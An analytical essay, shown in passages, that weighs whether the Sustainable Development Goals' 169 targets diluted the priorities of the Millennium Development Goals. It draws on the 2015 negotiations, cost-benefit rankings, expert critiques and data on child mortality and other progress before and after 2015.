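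Some of the countries that wanted changes made these fears look reasonable. Australia's delegate said the document did not go far enough and suggested checking whether each of the 169 targets could be improved. The American delegate rated 32 per cent of the targets as excellent, 50 per cent as needing clarity and 18 per cent as needing considerable work. Kamau warned that a review on Australia's scale could mean another working group and another year and a half. Sengupta reports that many developing countries, including Colombia and India, saw some merit in small corrections but ended the week more convinced that they should not allow them.

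Some delegations also objected to the corrections themselves. Some corrections moved deadlines from 2020 to 2030, and Mexico's delegate said that giving the biodiversity targets ten more years would be counter-productive. The European Union supported the exercise but thought some of the new wording made the targets less ambitious.

Vote trading cannot explain all of this. None of the 19 changes would have removed a goal, and filling in a blank seems harmless. The G77 also distrusted the document, asking who had written it and which groups they had consulted. Many governments were also attached to the list because of how they had produced it. Namibia's delegate, speaking for the African Group, said the Open Working Group had "indisputable legitimacy" as the only body authorised in Rio to define the goals. A government could hold that view even if it had no favourite goal to protect.

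The two diplomats kept going, and on 7 May they sent out a revised proposal covering 21 targets under 11 goals, with a reason for each change. IISD (2015) reports that it had no blank percentages left. Numbers or general phrases such as "substantially increase" had replaced them. The final agenda has no blanks either, but some of these corrections finished the text without making the targets more precise, because a government can't check its progress against "substantially" any better than against an "x". On 2 August, negotiators adopted the draft agenda by acclamation with all seventeen goals, according to GFDD (2015), a foundation that had sent observers.

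### What the mandate lacked

In Rio, governments had asked for a limited number of goals without setting a maximum, so no proposal could exceed it. A delegation that wanted another goal never had to say which one it should replace. If the maximum had been twelve, the sponsors of a thirteenth goal would have had to persuade the supporters of another to give theirs up.

A limit on the number of goals might still have changed less than Cameron hoped. Governments had limited the working group itself to 30 seats, then got round that limit by sharing them. They did so after the regions had spent six months unable to decide whom to nominate, according to One Country's *Did the creation of Agenda 2030 forge a new way of engaging*, a review of a book that Donoghue wrote with two other participants. Governments could have got round a limit on goals in a similar way, by putting more subjects into each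 one. Goal 9 already combines infrastructure, industry and innovation, and a list of twelve such goals could still have had 169 targets.

To shorten the list, governments would have needed a rule for choosing among subjects. The officials who compiled the MDGs had mostly left out subjects without solid data, which allowed them to turn a subject down without calling it unimportant. The Rio criteria helped little, because delegates could make almost any subject sound action-oriented and relevant to every country. By March 2015, some governments rejected ranking altogether. The Caribbean states wanted all goals and targets to have equal standing, and Ecuador's delegate, speaking for Latin America and the Caribbean, said that "no single target is less important than others".

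Even with a ceiling and a rule, someone would have needed the authority to reject goals. The co-chairs of the working group could turn down late proposals, but they needed the group's consent for the final list. Ban could suggest headings but could not remove a goal. The General Assembly could have cut the list, but its members were the governments that had just negotiated it. UN officials had decided what to leave out of the MDGs, but in Rio the G77 had refused to let the Secretary-General's appointees do so again.

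## What did critics say was lost, and what did defenders answer?

In the last week of March 2015, The Economist's *The 169 Commandments* (2015) compared the draft list with the Ten Commandments. The magazine thought global goals should steer money and policy to where they can do the most good. It called the draft so sprawling that it amounted to "a betrayal of the world's poorest people", and wanted it cut back to poverty, health and education. It put the cost of the targets at $2 trillion to $3 trillion a year. Jacobin's *The Problem with Saving the World* (2015) quotes that figure and the magazine's verdict of "worse than useless".

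### Where a dollar does the most good

Bjørn Lomborg, head of the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank, tried to quantify the argument about money. In 2014 and 2015 he had economists estimate the costs and benefits of more than 100 possible targets. *Weighing the World*, a 2015 dissertation by Anderljung, describes the method. The economists predicted what would happen if governments met a target and put a dollar value on each effect, including those that nobody buys or sells, such as an extra year of healthy life. Then they divided the total by the cost. A ratio of 30 means that each dollar spent brings benefits worth $30.

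To keep the studies comparable, the think tank told the economists to value a year of healthy life at $1,000 in one calculation and $5,000 in another. They also had to discount future benefits, giving less weight to later ones, once at 3 per cent a year and once at 5 per cent. The think tank then graded the working group's targets by their ratio of benefits to costs: 15 or more was "phenomenal", 5 to 15 good, 1 to 5 fair and anything below 1 poor. Targets with too little evidence got no grade.

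In *Smart Development Goals*, a panel of three economists (Kydland, Schelling and Stokey, two of them Nobel laureates) then chose the 19 targets it judged best, one more than the MDGs originally had. Halving malaria infections would cost $0.6 billion and save 440,000 lives a year. Cutting tuberculosis deaths by 90 per cent would cost $8 billion and save up to 1.3 million. The list also went beyond the MDGs' subjects to include freer trade, an end to fossil fuel subsidies and the protection of coral reefs.

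The panel did not choose targets by their benefit-cost ratios alone. It left out halving forest loss, which one study estimated would return between $30 and $137 per dollar, more than some of the targets it chose. Anderljung thinks the panel was correcting for less cautious assumptions in that study. The panel included eliminating violence against women and girls, although its summary gives only the damage that domestic abuse causes, $4.4 trillion, and no cost for ending it.

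Lomborg's main claim, in the Copenhagen Consensus Center's *Nobel Laureates Guide to Smarter Global Targets to 2030*, was that each dollar would bring $20 to $40 in benefits if the UN concentrated on the 19 targets, but less than $10 if money was spread evenly across all 169. Writing for the World Economic Forum (2015) shortly before the summit, he urged leaders to spend their time in New York cutting the list to 19, though he admitted this was unlikely.

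A hypothetical example shows how much concentrating money can matter. Suppose a donor has $100 and ten projects to choose from. One returns $50 per dollar and the other nine return $2. If the donor gives each project $10, the best one yields $500 and the other nine together yield $180, for a total of $680. Putting all $100 into the best project yields $5,000.

This comparison assumes that a longer list leads donors to spread their money evenly. But the SDGs allocate no money, and a government can sign up to a target on sustainable tourism without spending as much on it as on malaria. How much the longer list weakened priorities in practice therefore depends on whether it changed spending, which can be checked only against aid figures.

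The example also assumes that the best project earns the same return on every dollar, however much it receives. Suppose it returns $50 per dollar for the first $20 and $1 per dollar after that. Spending all $100 on it would then yield $1,080. The donor would do slightly better by giving it $20 and spending the other $80 elsewhere, which would yield $1,160. That is still 1.7 times the yield of the even split, compared with more than 7 times in the original example.

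*Why Measurement of Costs and Benefits Matters for the SDG Campaign* (Dercon and O'Connell 2018), a sympathetic foreword to Lomborg's book of the studies, treats diminishing returns as one of the main features of the results. Helping the last few people in a group usually costs more per person than helping the first, so Lomborg's economists rated the target of ending preventable newborn deaths as poor but would have rated a large reduction as good. Dercon and O'Connell conclude that the best use of a fixed budget will tend to meet many targets partially. Diminishing returns are therefore a reason to make targets less absolute, but do not by themselves favour a short list. Dercon and O'Connell base their case for a short list on fixed costs, because each target needs its own data, institutions and coalition of supporters before anyone can act on it effectively.

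The ratios are also uncertain. If the donor in the example chose a project at random, the average result would be $680, the same as from spreading the money, so concentrating helps only if the donor knows something about which projects are better. Lomborg's economists did know something, but their grades depended partly on assumptions. For a project that pays out for ever, Dercon and O'Connell calculate the ratio as the yearly benefit per dollar of cost, divided by the discount rate. A project that returns 60 cents a year for each dollar invested scores 20 at a discount rate of 3 per cent and 12 at 5 per cent, which lowers its grade from "phenomenal" to good. The studies also differed in what they counted. The one on schooling left out wider effects such as lower birth rates and better institutions, which Dercon and O'Connell think are essential.

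Another objection is that some benefits should not be ranked by their cost-benefit ratio. Suppose a programme takes a dollar from someone who lives on $40 a day and gives it to someone who lives on $2. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis gives this a ratio of 1, or less after administrative costs, since one person gains what the other loses. If the analyst assumes that a dollar is worth twice as much to someone with half the income, as one standard formula does, the ratio is 20. Dercon and O'Connell note that if everyone has a right to a minimum income, only another right can compete with it, however low the ratio.

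Lomborg's think tank published some of these objections itself. Webb, in *Post-2015 Consensus*, agreed that someone needed to criticise the proposed goals but argued that the ratios leave out how health targets help one another and are poorly suited to valuing a human rights approach. Kickbusch (2015) asked whether the SDGs were not supposed to go beyond the "charity model", in which rich countries pay to fix poor countries' problems. According to Anderljung, the think tank accepted that political arguments and rights could also shape the choice of goals, and wanted its results to weigh heavily in the decision without settling it.

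In 2023, halfway to the SDGs' deadline, the think tank published a list of twelve policies for the poorer half of the world. They covered tuberculosis, malaria, child immunisation, maternal and newborn health, nutrition, chronic disease, schooling, agricultural research, land rights, online government purchasing, trade and skilled migration. Its economists estimated that the twelve would cost an average of $41 billion a year, save 4.2 million lives a year and bring benefits worth $2.1 trillion, or about $52 for every dollar spent. By their estimates, child immunisation would return more than $100 per dollar, securing land rights in rural Africa $18, and more skilled migration within Africa $4 to $7. Wider mobile phone coverage, with an estimated return of $17 per dollar in 2015, no longer qualified because most countries had already achieved it.

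The Copenhagen Consensus Center said it was asking where "a few billion more dollars" would help most. This is narrower than the 2015 claim. A government could accept it, pay for all twelve policies and still keep the seventeen goals.

### Whether the list gives any guidance

Even if all 169 targets were equally good value, critics could still object that the list was unranked, so a minister could not tell from it what to do first. William Easterly, an economist and well-known sceptic of aid, made this objection in *Foreign Policy* days after governments adopted the goals. *Easterly on the SDGs* (Betteridge, 2015) quotes him as saying that "everything is top priority, which means nothing is a priority". Lomborg wrote much the same in Time's *The U.N. Chose Way Too Many New Development Goals*.

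Easterly also thought the SDGs had lost the MDGs' purpose, which was to raise more foreign aid, and that they "just change the subject". He overstated this, because the SDGs do cover aid. A commenter on Betteridge's post pointed out that Target 17.2 is for rich countries to keep their aid promises, including the old one to give 0.7 per cent of national income. But the aid target was now one of 169. Easterly did see some use in the goals as rhetoric that might persuade people in rich countries to care about the world's poor.

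Scientific American's *Sustainable Development Goals Offer Something for Everyone--and Will Not Work* argues that agricultural development has to come before adaptation to climate change, and that funding should follow the same order. Weather services can advise farmers on the best time to prepare their fields, but a farmer without a plough or an animal to pull it can't act on that advice. The SDGs list hunger, climate, water and inequality without putting them in order. The essay blames the open drafting process for goals that protect "everyone's current interests, except perhaps those of the global poor".

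Charles Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, argued in the center's *MDGs to SDGs* (2015) that the MDGs worked, so far as they did, as a justification for aid. They were short, numerical and broadly achievable, so campaigners could use them to put pressure on politicians. He called the new drafts "overwrought and obese". They promised to end hunger, AIDS, malaria and all violence against women within sixteen years, and Kenny knew of no plausible scenario in which that would happen. The drafts were also an incomplete vision of a better world, because governments had left out free elections, freedom of speech and the rights of gay people to preserve the consensus.

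He also noticed that a long list encourages people to lengthen it. Nutrition campaigners found that their subject appeared only once in the targets, and the *Global Nutrition Report* of 2014 called for more effort to include it. One entry among 169 no longer shows that governments think an issue is important.

Although Kenny described the list harshly, he suggested another use for it, since governments would not shorten it. When a UN document mentions a subject, campaigners can argue that their government has already accepted the principle, and the mention may prompt officials to collect figures. He thought that including maternal mortality in the MDGs might have helped to get it measured. Among the new targets, he praised the one on legal identity and birth registration, because more than a third of births go unregistered and anyone can count them. If this was the list's purpose, he wrote,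 negotiators should add as many neglected subjects as they could.

Homi Kharas of the Brookings Institution, another Washington think tank, defended the goals on similar grounds. In his reply to Easterly, *I expect great outcomes from the Sustainable Development Goals*, he argued that they give "legitimacy and ammunition" to people who are pressing for new laws in their own countries. He said one reason for the "big tent" was that many such groups need support. A campaigner for clean water can cite the water target as long as the government has signed it, whether or not water ranks above education.

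Scientists reviewing the goals in 2015 pointed out that the public finds a few headings easier to understand, but the officials who do the work respond to targets in their own field. Merging the goals could therefore leave some officials with nothing specific to act on. The scientists recommended grouping the goals for the public and keeping all seventeen for governments. Ban's six elements would have allowed roughly that.

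Dercon and O'Connell raise an accountability problem that this answer does not solve. They think the MDGs made donors and governments more accountable because neither could publicly disown a target such as halving poverty. When the UN describes 169 targets as indivisible and interlinked, almost any project can count as progress on something. If a project fails, the people who ran it can blame others for doing too little on the targets it depended on. The two economists accept that the list had to grow somewhat to include the environment and win global support, but they think a target makes someone accountable only if it is clear who should meet it.

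### How scientists graded the targets

Critics also said that many targets were too vague to mean anything. Two international bodies representing scientists, the International Council for Science (ICSU) and the International Social Science Council (ISSC), examined the targets while governments could still change the text. For their *Review of Targets for the Sustainable Development Goals* (2015), more than 40 researchers rated each target on the working group's list green, amber or red. They considered whether scientific evidence supported the target, whether it took account of economic, social and environmental concerns together, and whether it was specific enough for governments to carry out and monitor.

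| Grade | Targets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Well developed | 49 | 29% |
| Should be more specific | 91 | 54% |
| Requires significant work | 29 | 17% |

ICSU's *Global Sustainable Development Goals need clearer, more measurable targets* (2015), the press release for the review, described the last group of targets more harshly, as "weak or non-essential".

The reviewers called Target 1.3 the most important of the poverty goal's targets on specific policies. The target is for governments to provide "nationally appropriate social protection systems and measures for all, including floors", where "floors" means a basic level of income and services below which nobody should fall. But they found Target 1.4 "far too complicated and multi-faceted to be useful and measurable". That target covers equal rights to economic resources, basic services, land, inheritance, natural resources, new technology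 and financial services, all in one sentence. The reviewers wanted to replace it with a target of equal access to social, health and education services by 2030.

The reviewers thought a target could be good without being precise. Target 1.3, on social protection systems, has no number and lets governments decide what is "nationally appropriate", but the reviewers valued it because research suggests that such systems reduce poverty. Target 3.1 is to bring maternal deaths below 70 per 100,000 births worldwide, and the reviewers objected that countries varied too much for this to be meaningful. The grades are also the opinions of small teams, each working on its own goal (two people for poverty, one for education), so an amber grade in one chapter may not mean quite the same as in another.

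The review found many of the environmental targets "considerably more vague" than most of the social ones, citing the promise to "ensure sustainable food production systems". This bears on the charge of dilution, because the subjects that gained most from the longer list tended to get the weakest promises. Vandemoortele (2018), in *From simple-minded MDGs to muddle-headed SDGs*, makes a similar criticism. He sees high inequality and environmental sustainability as the two challenges that remained after the MDGs, and thinks shortcomings in the relevant targets let the SDGs avoid both.

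Yet the reviewers called the SDGs as a whole a major improvement on the MDGs. They had graded the targets on how well they were written, but based this overall judgement on what the targets covered. The MDGs had neglected inequality, wasteful consumption, weak institutions and most environmental damage, all of which the reviewers considered obstacles to lasting development. A vague target on inequality was a start, and governments could make it more specific.

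Governments did little of this before they adopted the goals. The scientists had found fault with 120 targets, but the revision that Kamau and Donoghue proposed in May 2015 covered only 21. The scientists did not always ask for shorter wording. They suggested several mergers, such as combining two targets on farm productivity into one, but they also proposed an extra target on nutrition. Under the education chapter's proposal, the title of Goal 4 would have grown from 13 words to 57.

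### The case against the short list

Besides making the case for the new list, defenders of the SDGs could argue that the old one had done harm. Some of the strongest evidence comes from research on the MDGs' use of numbers. In *The Power of Numbers*, Fukuda-Parr, Yamin and Greenstein (2014) regard numbers as the great strength of global goals but note that they also simplify. According to the Milano School (2014), where Fukuda-Parr was a professor, the project's eleven case studies found that the MDGs could distort priorities by narrowing policy agendas, creating perverse incentives and shaping how people talked about development.

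Fukuda-Parr argues in ECDPM's *MDG Strengths as Weaknesses* that the MDGs turned reproductive health, for example, into a medical objective. That influenced where money went and pushed aside women's choice and dignity, along with the social changes both depend on. On this view, a subject can lose much of what its advocates cared about even when it has its own target.

This research undermines the idea that the MDGs were a neutral statement of what mattered most, but it does not amount to a case for 169 targets. Fukuda-Parr and Yamin (2015) write that any target distorts to some extent because it reduces a problem to a number, but that badly chosen targets and indicators distort more. Better targets could have avoided part of the damage without a longer list, and a long list can have bad targets too.

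Lant Pritchett, a development economist, went further in the Center for Global Development's *The New Global Goals Spell the End of Kinky Development* (2015). He called the MDGs narrow, biased and "kinky", by which he meant that they set a low bar and left out any progress above it. Lifting everybody just to the bar would put a kink in a graph of living standards at that point. In Pakistan, 88 per cent of people already had an improved source of water in 2000, so the country could meet the target of halving the rest by reaching another 6 per cent. Only 28 per cent had piped water at home, which the MDGs did not count. Colombia met the target on gender equality because girls were more likely than boys to be in school, but 44 per cent of women who had ever married had suffered violence from their husband or partner.

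He also compared the MDGs with the UN's MY World survey, in which people picked six priorities out of sixteen. More than 5.7 million people in poorer countries took part, and they put education, health care, jobs and honest government at the top, followed by several kinds of infrastructure. The MDGs had no target for energy or transport and barely mentioned good government. Pritchett acknowledges that the survey was not representative. Respondents were also choosing what mattered most to them and their families, not what international goals should cover.

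Pritchett expected the SDGs to achieve nothing, but he thought them "worthless and yet worth it" because a list with no effect was better than one that pointed governments in the wrong direction. His argument against setting a low bar is weaker for goals meant for the worst off, since a low bar makes sense if the aim is to reach the people below it first. Pritchett himself says that the MDGs could have been a popular national agenda in the very poorest African countries.

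Defenders also argued that the problems are linked. According to Kharas, people who worked on peace, development and the environment had spent years competing for the same money, and the SDGs brought them together. The scientific review gives the example of irrigation, which helps farmers grow more but needs a steady supply of fresh water; using water efficiently makes both possible. Clearing land to feed more people can also destroy wildlife and pollute rivers. Even The Economist's editors saw "truth" in the argument that reducing poverty takes many kinds of change.

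But links between problems do not show that a list should include all of them. A government that understands irrigation might decide to fix the water supply first, but to do so it needs to know which link matters most, and the SDGs offer little guidance on that. The scientists found that the goals followed a "silo approach", with each set out mostly in isolation, and warned that the goals as a whole might not be internally consistent. They wanted governments to explain the main trade-offs in a separate document.

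Defenders also argued that the SDGs were more legitimate. International officials had selected the MDGs and set most of them for poor countries only, whereas governments from every region had negotiated the SDGs and would all have to report on them. The General Assembly presented the agenda's breadth as an achievement, declaring that leaders had never before pledged common action across "such a broad and universal policy agenda" (quoted in E-International Relations' *The Sustainable Development Goals*). Pritchett gives a practical reason why legitimacy might matter. Donors had promised to follow the priorities of the countries they helped, but expected those priorities to be the MDGs. He recalls that governments increasingly asked aid officials whether they wanted to discuss the national agenda or the MDGs.

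Lomborg rejected the goals' universal scope. In *SDGs: Far Too Many Promises*, he said it was a planning flaw to make one set of promises for the richest and the poorest people, and that nobody in American, German or British politics frames domestic debates around the SDGs. If he is right, universality has changed less in rich countries than its supporters hoped. It may still have mattered to poor countries that rich countries had accepted the same goals.

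### Facts and values

Lomborg and the scientific reviewers disagreed about Target 1.3, on social protection. The reviewers praised it as a policy backed by good evidence, while Lomborg called it "wildly optimistic" because it could cost a trillion dollars a year. Both may be correct. Better research could narrow the cost estimate and show how far such systems reduce poverty, but it could not determine whether a trillion dollars a year is too much to pay for something many people regard as a right.

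How much extra weight to give the poorest is a moral question, and so is whether global goals should be for them or for everyone. Economists can calculate what follows from each answer, as Dercon and O'Connell do with their income weights, but not which answer is right. Who should choose the goals is also a moral question. Someone who thinks governments must consent to their own priorities will accept some loss of focus to get that consent, but someone who judges a list only by its results will not.

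Other parts of the dispute are factual. Easterly and Kenny thought a long list would give governments less direction, while Kharas thought it would mobilise more people. He pointed to promises made around the summit, including 30,000 more peacekeeping troops and $60 million worth of satellite images from the private company Planet Labs. The timing alone does not show that the SDGs caused either promise.

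Critics and defenders also both assumed that the MDGs had changed what governments did. Sachs, in *From Millennium Development Goals to Sustainable Development Goals*, credited the eight goals with raising awareness and political pressure because they were easy to understand. Pritchett accused them of diverting governments from what their citizens wanted. Kenny doubted that the goals had changed much in developing countries. If he was right, there was less focus for a longer list to lose, and the short list had also done less damage. Kharas ended his reply by asking Easterly for a list of the harm the SDGs had caused, and suggested that the two of them compare notes in five years.

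## Did progress slow when the list grew?

Progress on several of the MDGs' main subjects, including child deaths, has been slower since 2015 than before. Critics of the longer list would expect this, but the slowdown may have other causes. Their argument also depends on whether progress sped up under the MDGs, and whether the goals contributed to that.

### Lives saved above the trend

In 2015 a Financial Times editorial dismissed the MDGs as a "bureaucratic accounting exercise" with little effect on reality. McArthur and Rasmussen (2018) tested part of that view by asking whether progress in developing countries had simply followed its earlier trend. For each indicator, they counted the countries where progress sped up after 2000 and checked whether the average country's pace had changed by more than chance would explain. They then estimated how many lives the change in pace had saved. McArthur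 had managed the UN Millennium Project, which advised Annan on the goals, so he had a stake in the result.

The study estimates lives saved against two counterfactuals. Counterfactual A assumes that each country's average pace of progress from 1990 to 2000 continued until 2015. Counterfactual B uses the pace from 1996 to 2001 instead. McArthur and Rasmussen (2017), in *Change of Pace*, an earlier version of the study covering 154 countries, explain why they added B. Progress was unusually slow in the early 1990s, just after the Cold War, so a baseline that includes those years can make later progress look better than it was. B also accounts for how few people mentioned the MDGs before 2002.

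The choice of baseline period matters a great deal. Suppose a country's child death rate fell by 4 per cent a year, from 100 per 1,000 births in 2000 to 54 in 2015. Suppose also that it had fallen by an average of 2 per cent a year over the whole of the 1990s, but by 3 per cent a year in the late 1990s. If the trend for the whole decade had continued, the rate would have reached 74 in 2015, so the gain is 20 deaths per 1,000 births. If the late-1990s trend had continued, the rate would have reached 63, so the gain is only 9.

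The two researchers estimated that faster progress saved between 20.9 million and 30.3 million lives. According to their Brookings summary, *Taking stock (once more) of the Millennium Development Goal era*, these were 9.7 million to 18.7 million young children, 7.7 million people who would have died of HIV/AIDS, about 3.2 million who would have died of tuberculosis, and 400,000 to 657,000 women who would have died in pregnancy or childbirth. The range reflects the two baselines and is not a margin of error. The estimates also change when official data are revised, and the HIV/AIDS figure was 8.7 million in the 2017 version.

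About two-thirds of the lives saved were in sub-Saharan Africa. In the 2017 version, China and India together accounted for only about a fifth, which counts against the common claim that they produced most of the improvement. Latin America, by contrast, reduced child deaths more slowly than in the 1990s, though from a much better starting point.

Outside health the results were less impressive. More children finished primary school and extreme poverty fell faster than expected from earlier trends, but results on hunger, water and sanitation were mixed. On the environment, the researchers found no systematic sign of faster progress. Only 37 of 150 countries did better than before at expanding their forests, mostly by small amounts, and developing countries as a whole lost more than 700,000 square kilometres of forest between 2000 and 2015. Environmental sustainability was one of only eight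 goals, so a place on a short list was not enough to speed up progress.

### When the pace changed

Friedman (2013), in *Causal Inference and the Millennium Development Goals (MDGs)*, asked in which year progress had changed pace. He reasoned that if an improvement began in 2000 or earlier, the MDGs could not have started it. He used an interrupted time series, which fits a trend to an indicator and allows that trend to jump or change slope in one year. He tried every year from 1992 to 2008, kept the one that best fitted the data, and checked whether the change was statistically significant. He did this for low-income countries alone and for a wider group of developing countries, each time with and without the countries that most influenced the result.

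In all four versions, about half the MDG indicators showed no change of pace, and about a third had begun improving faster before 2001. These included child mortality and the share of young people with HIV. Only one indicator, the burden of debt payments, consistently improved faster from 2001 onwards.

Friedman also looked at indicators outside the MDGs, and nearly all continued on their earlier trends. Progress on the MDGs' subjects therefore differed from progress elsewhere, but much of the difference predates the list. He attributes this to campaigns that governments and UN agencies had already launched on these subjects in the 1990s, at the conferences from which officials later took the goals. If he is right, the single-issue campaigns may have done more than the list that combined them. He warns that he chose the comparison indicators based on what data existed, and that others might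 be more suitable.

Friedman's results and those of McArthur and Rasmussen can both be right, though they seem to conflict. If progress on some problem was slowest in 1995, picked up over the next ten years and then settled at twice its old pace, Friedman's method would date the change to 1995, and the MDGs would get no credit. McArthur and Rasmussen would find a much higher average pace after 2000 than before. They use a similar example to argue that explaining the lasting rise in pace matters more than explaining the year it began.

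They also differed in what they measured. Friedman tested for a change across developing countries in general, and acknowledges that he could have missed one confined to sub-Saharan Africa, where most of the lives were saved. He used yearly figures for each country, whereas a total of lives saved gives most weight to the countries with the most deaths to prevent. For HIV he used the share of people infected, which can stay high while deaths fall because people on treatment live longer. He left out maternal mortality, hunger and primary school completion for lack of data.

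Neither study shows what the goals caused. McArthur and Rasmussen say they did not test for causation. Where an improvement was already under way, Friedman can rule out that the MDGs started it, but he says he cannot rule out that they kept it going or prevented a slowdown.

Economic growth, rather than the goals, could explain the faster progress. In the Institute of Economic Affairs' *Did the Millennium Development Goals change trends in child mortality?*, Declan French describes his study of 129 developing countries. Child mortality fell faster after 2000, and he found that rising incomes explained more of this change than any other factor he examined. Government health spending and coverage of one of the main childhood vaccines also grew faster, but in his analysis neither accounted for the fall in deaths. McArthur and Rasmussen offer a general reply to this kind of argument. They say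 that anyone who credits growth must explain why the same growth came with rapid gains on child deaths and AIDS but not on drinking water.

So there was probably some momentum to lose in 2015, mainly in health and in the poorest countries. It is unknown how much of that momentum came from having a short list.

### The pace after 2015

*How is the world doing on the SDGs?* (Kharas, McArthur and Onyechi, 2024) compares each country's average pace of progress from 2005 to 2015 with its pace since then, using 24 indicators with data for at least 100 countries. Nine indicators improved more slowly after 2015, eight showed no significant change and three improved faster. The other four had too little data from before 2015 to compare.

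The table sorts the 20 indicators by whether the MDGs already covered the subject. Stunting (being too short for one's age) counts as an old subject because the MDGs tracked underweight children.

| Pace after 2015 | Already covered by the MDGs | New with the SDGs |
|---|---|---|
| Faster | New HIV infections; HIV treatment | Electricity |
| No significant change | Tuberculosis; malaria; family planning; women in parliament; drinking water; greenhouse gas emissions | Overweight children; deaths from chronic disease |
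| Slower | Extreme poverty; undernourishment; stunting; maternal mortality; child mortality; primary school completion; sanitation | Secondary school completion; road deaths |

Progress slowed on seven of the fifteen old subjects and two of the five new ones. If governments had moved their efforts from the old subjects to the new, the new ones should have done noticeably better, and there is little sign that they did. But five indicators are too few to settle the matter. Kharas and his colleagues found no suitable data for the goals on jobs, inequality, cities, consumption or peace, which include many of the subjects the SDGs added.

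The two HIV indicators count against the view that the longer list weakened every older priority. In low-income countries, the share of people with HIV who receive treatment had been rising by 3.5 percentage points a year, and after 2015 it rose by 4.8 points a year.

Child mortality fits the critics' case much better. Kharas and colleagues found that progress slowed significantly in 42 low- and middle-income countries and sped up significantly in only 20. Annual child deaths still fell, from 6.1 million in 2015 to 4.9 million in 2022, but more slowly than before. The United Nations' *The Sustainable Development Goals Report 2026* (2026) has figures up to 2024, enough to calculate the average annual decline.

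| Period | Deaths before age five per 1,000 births | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 76.7 to 62.3 | 4.2% |
| 2005–2010 | 62.3 to 50.6 | 4.2% |
| 2010–2015 | 50.6 to 42.9 | 3.3% |
| 2015–2020 | 42.9 to 39.2 | 1.8% |
| 2020–2024 | 39.2 to 37.4 | 1.2% |

The rate fell by 3.9 per cent a year over the whole MDG period and has fallen by 1.5 per cent a year since 2015. UNICEF's *2025 Child Mortality Report Key facts* (2026) puts the earlier pace at 2.5 times the later one. The pace dropped most sharply after 2015, as the critics would predict. But some of the slowdown came in the five years before governments adopted the SDGs, so Friedman's point about timing applies here too.

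If the child mortality rate had kept falling by 3.9 per cent a year after 2015, it would have been about 30 per 1,000 in 2024 instead of 37, and roughly 900,000 fewer children would have died that year. The estimate that the MDGs saved millions of lives comes from the same kind of calculation, which measures a change of pace but not its cause. Anyone who credits the MDGs with saving all of those lives would, to be consistent, have to blame the SDGs for these additional deaths.

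A broader study, *Country-specific progress toward the Sustainable Development Goals* (Xing, Lu and colleagues, 2025), had less gloomy results. It scored 167 countries from 0 to 100 on each of 117 indicators and compared how fast the scores rose before and after 2015. Among scores of 90 or below in 2015, progress was faster after that year in about 44 per cent of cases and slower in about 43 per cent.

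How progress changed depended on where a country started. Among scores below 50, progress sped up more often than it slowed down (25 per cent of all cases against 16). Among scores between 70 and 90, it slowed down more often than it sped up (16 per cent against 10). In the low group, countries most often sped up on Goal 9, a new goal covering industry and research. In the high group, they most often slowed down on health, especially vaccination.

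Countries with high vaccination rates have less left to gain, whatever else is on the list, so this pattern may not mean that new subjects gained at the expense of old ones. The researchers also counted any difference in pace, however small, and sorting countries by their 2015 scores produces some of the pattern by itself. If a country had an unusually bad year in 2015, its progress looks slow up to that year and fast afterwards.

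### Why the share of targets met is a poor guide

The best-known figures on the SDGs are about targets. In its 2026 report, the United Nations assessed the 139 targets for which it had enough data. It found that 36 per cent were on track or making moderate progress, including 15 per cent that were on track or already met. Another 49 per cent were moving too slowly or not at all, and the remaining 15 per cent had fallen below their 2015 level. The SDG Transformation Center's *Sustainable Development Report 2026* (2026) gives a similar figure for targets on track, less than 20 per cent, and predicts that the world will miss all seventeen goals.

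Comparing these figures with the MDGs' record is weak evidence that the shorter list worked better, because the share of targets met depends on which targets are on the list. Suppose a list has 20 targets and 10 are on track. Governments then add 100 targets on neglected subjects, of which 20 are on track. The share falls from 50 per cent to 25 per cent, even though none of the original 20 is doing worse. A share also gives a target on sustainable tourism the same weight as one on child deaths.

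The SDG targets are often harder, too. A government that halved extreme poverty again would now miss the target, which is to end it. The MDGs also counted progress from 1990, ten years before they were set.

Child mortality shows that whether a target is met can be a misleading measure of progress. Under the MDGs, deaths fell quickly in developing countries, but the 53 per cent cut in their rate missed the target of two-thirds. The SDG target is for every country to have no more than 25 deaths per 1,000 births by 2030. By 2024, 134 countries had met it, but many of them were rich countries that were below 25 long before 2015, and progress worldwide had slowed to less than half its earlier pace.

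*How the Millennium Development Goals are Unfair to Africa* (Easterly, 2008) makes a similar complaint about the earlier list. It argues that arbitrary choices in the design of the targets made Africa less likely to meet them, even where its progress matched or beat that of other regions. Campaigners then said that Africa would miss every goal, which made its successes look like failures. McArthur and Rasmussen's estimates support Easterly's argument, since most of the lives saved were in Africa, the region with the worst reputation for missing targets.

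### What else changed

Kharas and colleagues point out that many SDG indicators were off course before 2020, although the pandemic is the most common explanation for the goals' poor results. A forecast made in 2019 already showed the decline in extreme poverty levelling off, and forecasts made after the pandemic give a similar number of poor people in 2030. Child mortality was also falling less than half as fast as before in 2015 to 2020, a period almost entirely before COVID-19. The pandemic still did real damage in sub-Saharan Africa, where extreme poverty rose by two percentage points and took until 2025 to return to its earlier level.

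The record 23 per cent fall in aid in 2025 also came too late to explain the slowdown, because the latest child mortality figures are for 2024. The cuts may well slow progress from now on. Even without any further slowdown, 27.3 million children under five are projected to die between 2025 and 2030, according to *Levels and trends in child mortality* (2026) by UN IGME, the group of UN agencies that produces the official estimates.

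Debt is a better candidate explanation. The one clear improvement Friedman found after 2001 was in debt payments, at a time when creditors were cancelling the debts of many poor countries. The burden has since grown again. According to the UN, low- and middle-income countries paid $415 billion in interest on their foreign debts in 2024, up from $190 billion in 2015. For three years running, they have paid more to their lenders than they received in new loans. A health ministry in such a country might have less to spend even without the SDGs.

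War matters partly because many of the remaining problems are in countries affected by it. Nearly half of the children who died before the age of five in 2024 lived in fragile or conflict-affected places, where the death rate is almost three times as high as elsewhere. Kharas and colleagues give a similar explanation for slower progress on poverty. As other countries have escaped poverty, a larger share of the people who remain poor live in countries at war or with weak governments, where progress is hardest. Average global progress would then slow even if every government tried as hard as before.

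Uneven population growth also slows the fall in the global child mortality rate, even if no country's own progress slows. Between 2012 and 2024 the number of children under five grew by 20 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa, where child mortality is highest, and fell by 6 per cent in Southern Asia. But this shift cannot explain why progress slowed in 42 individual countries.

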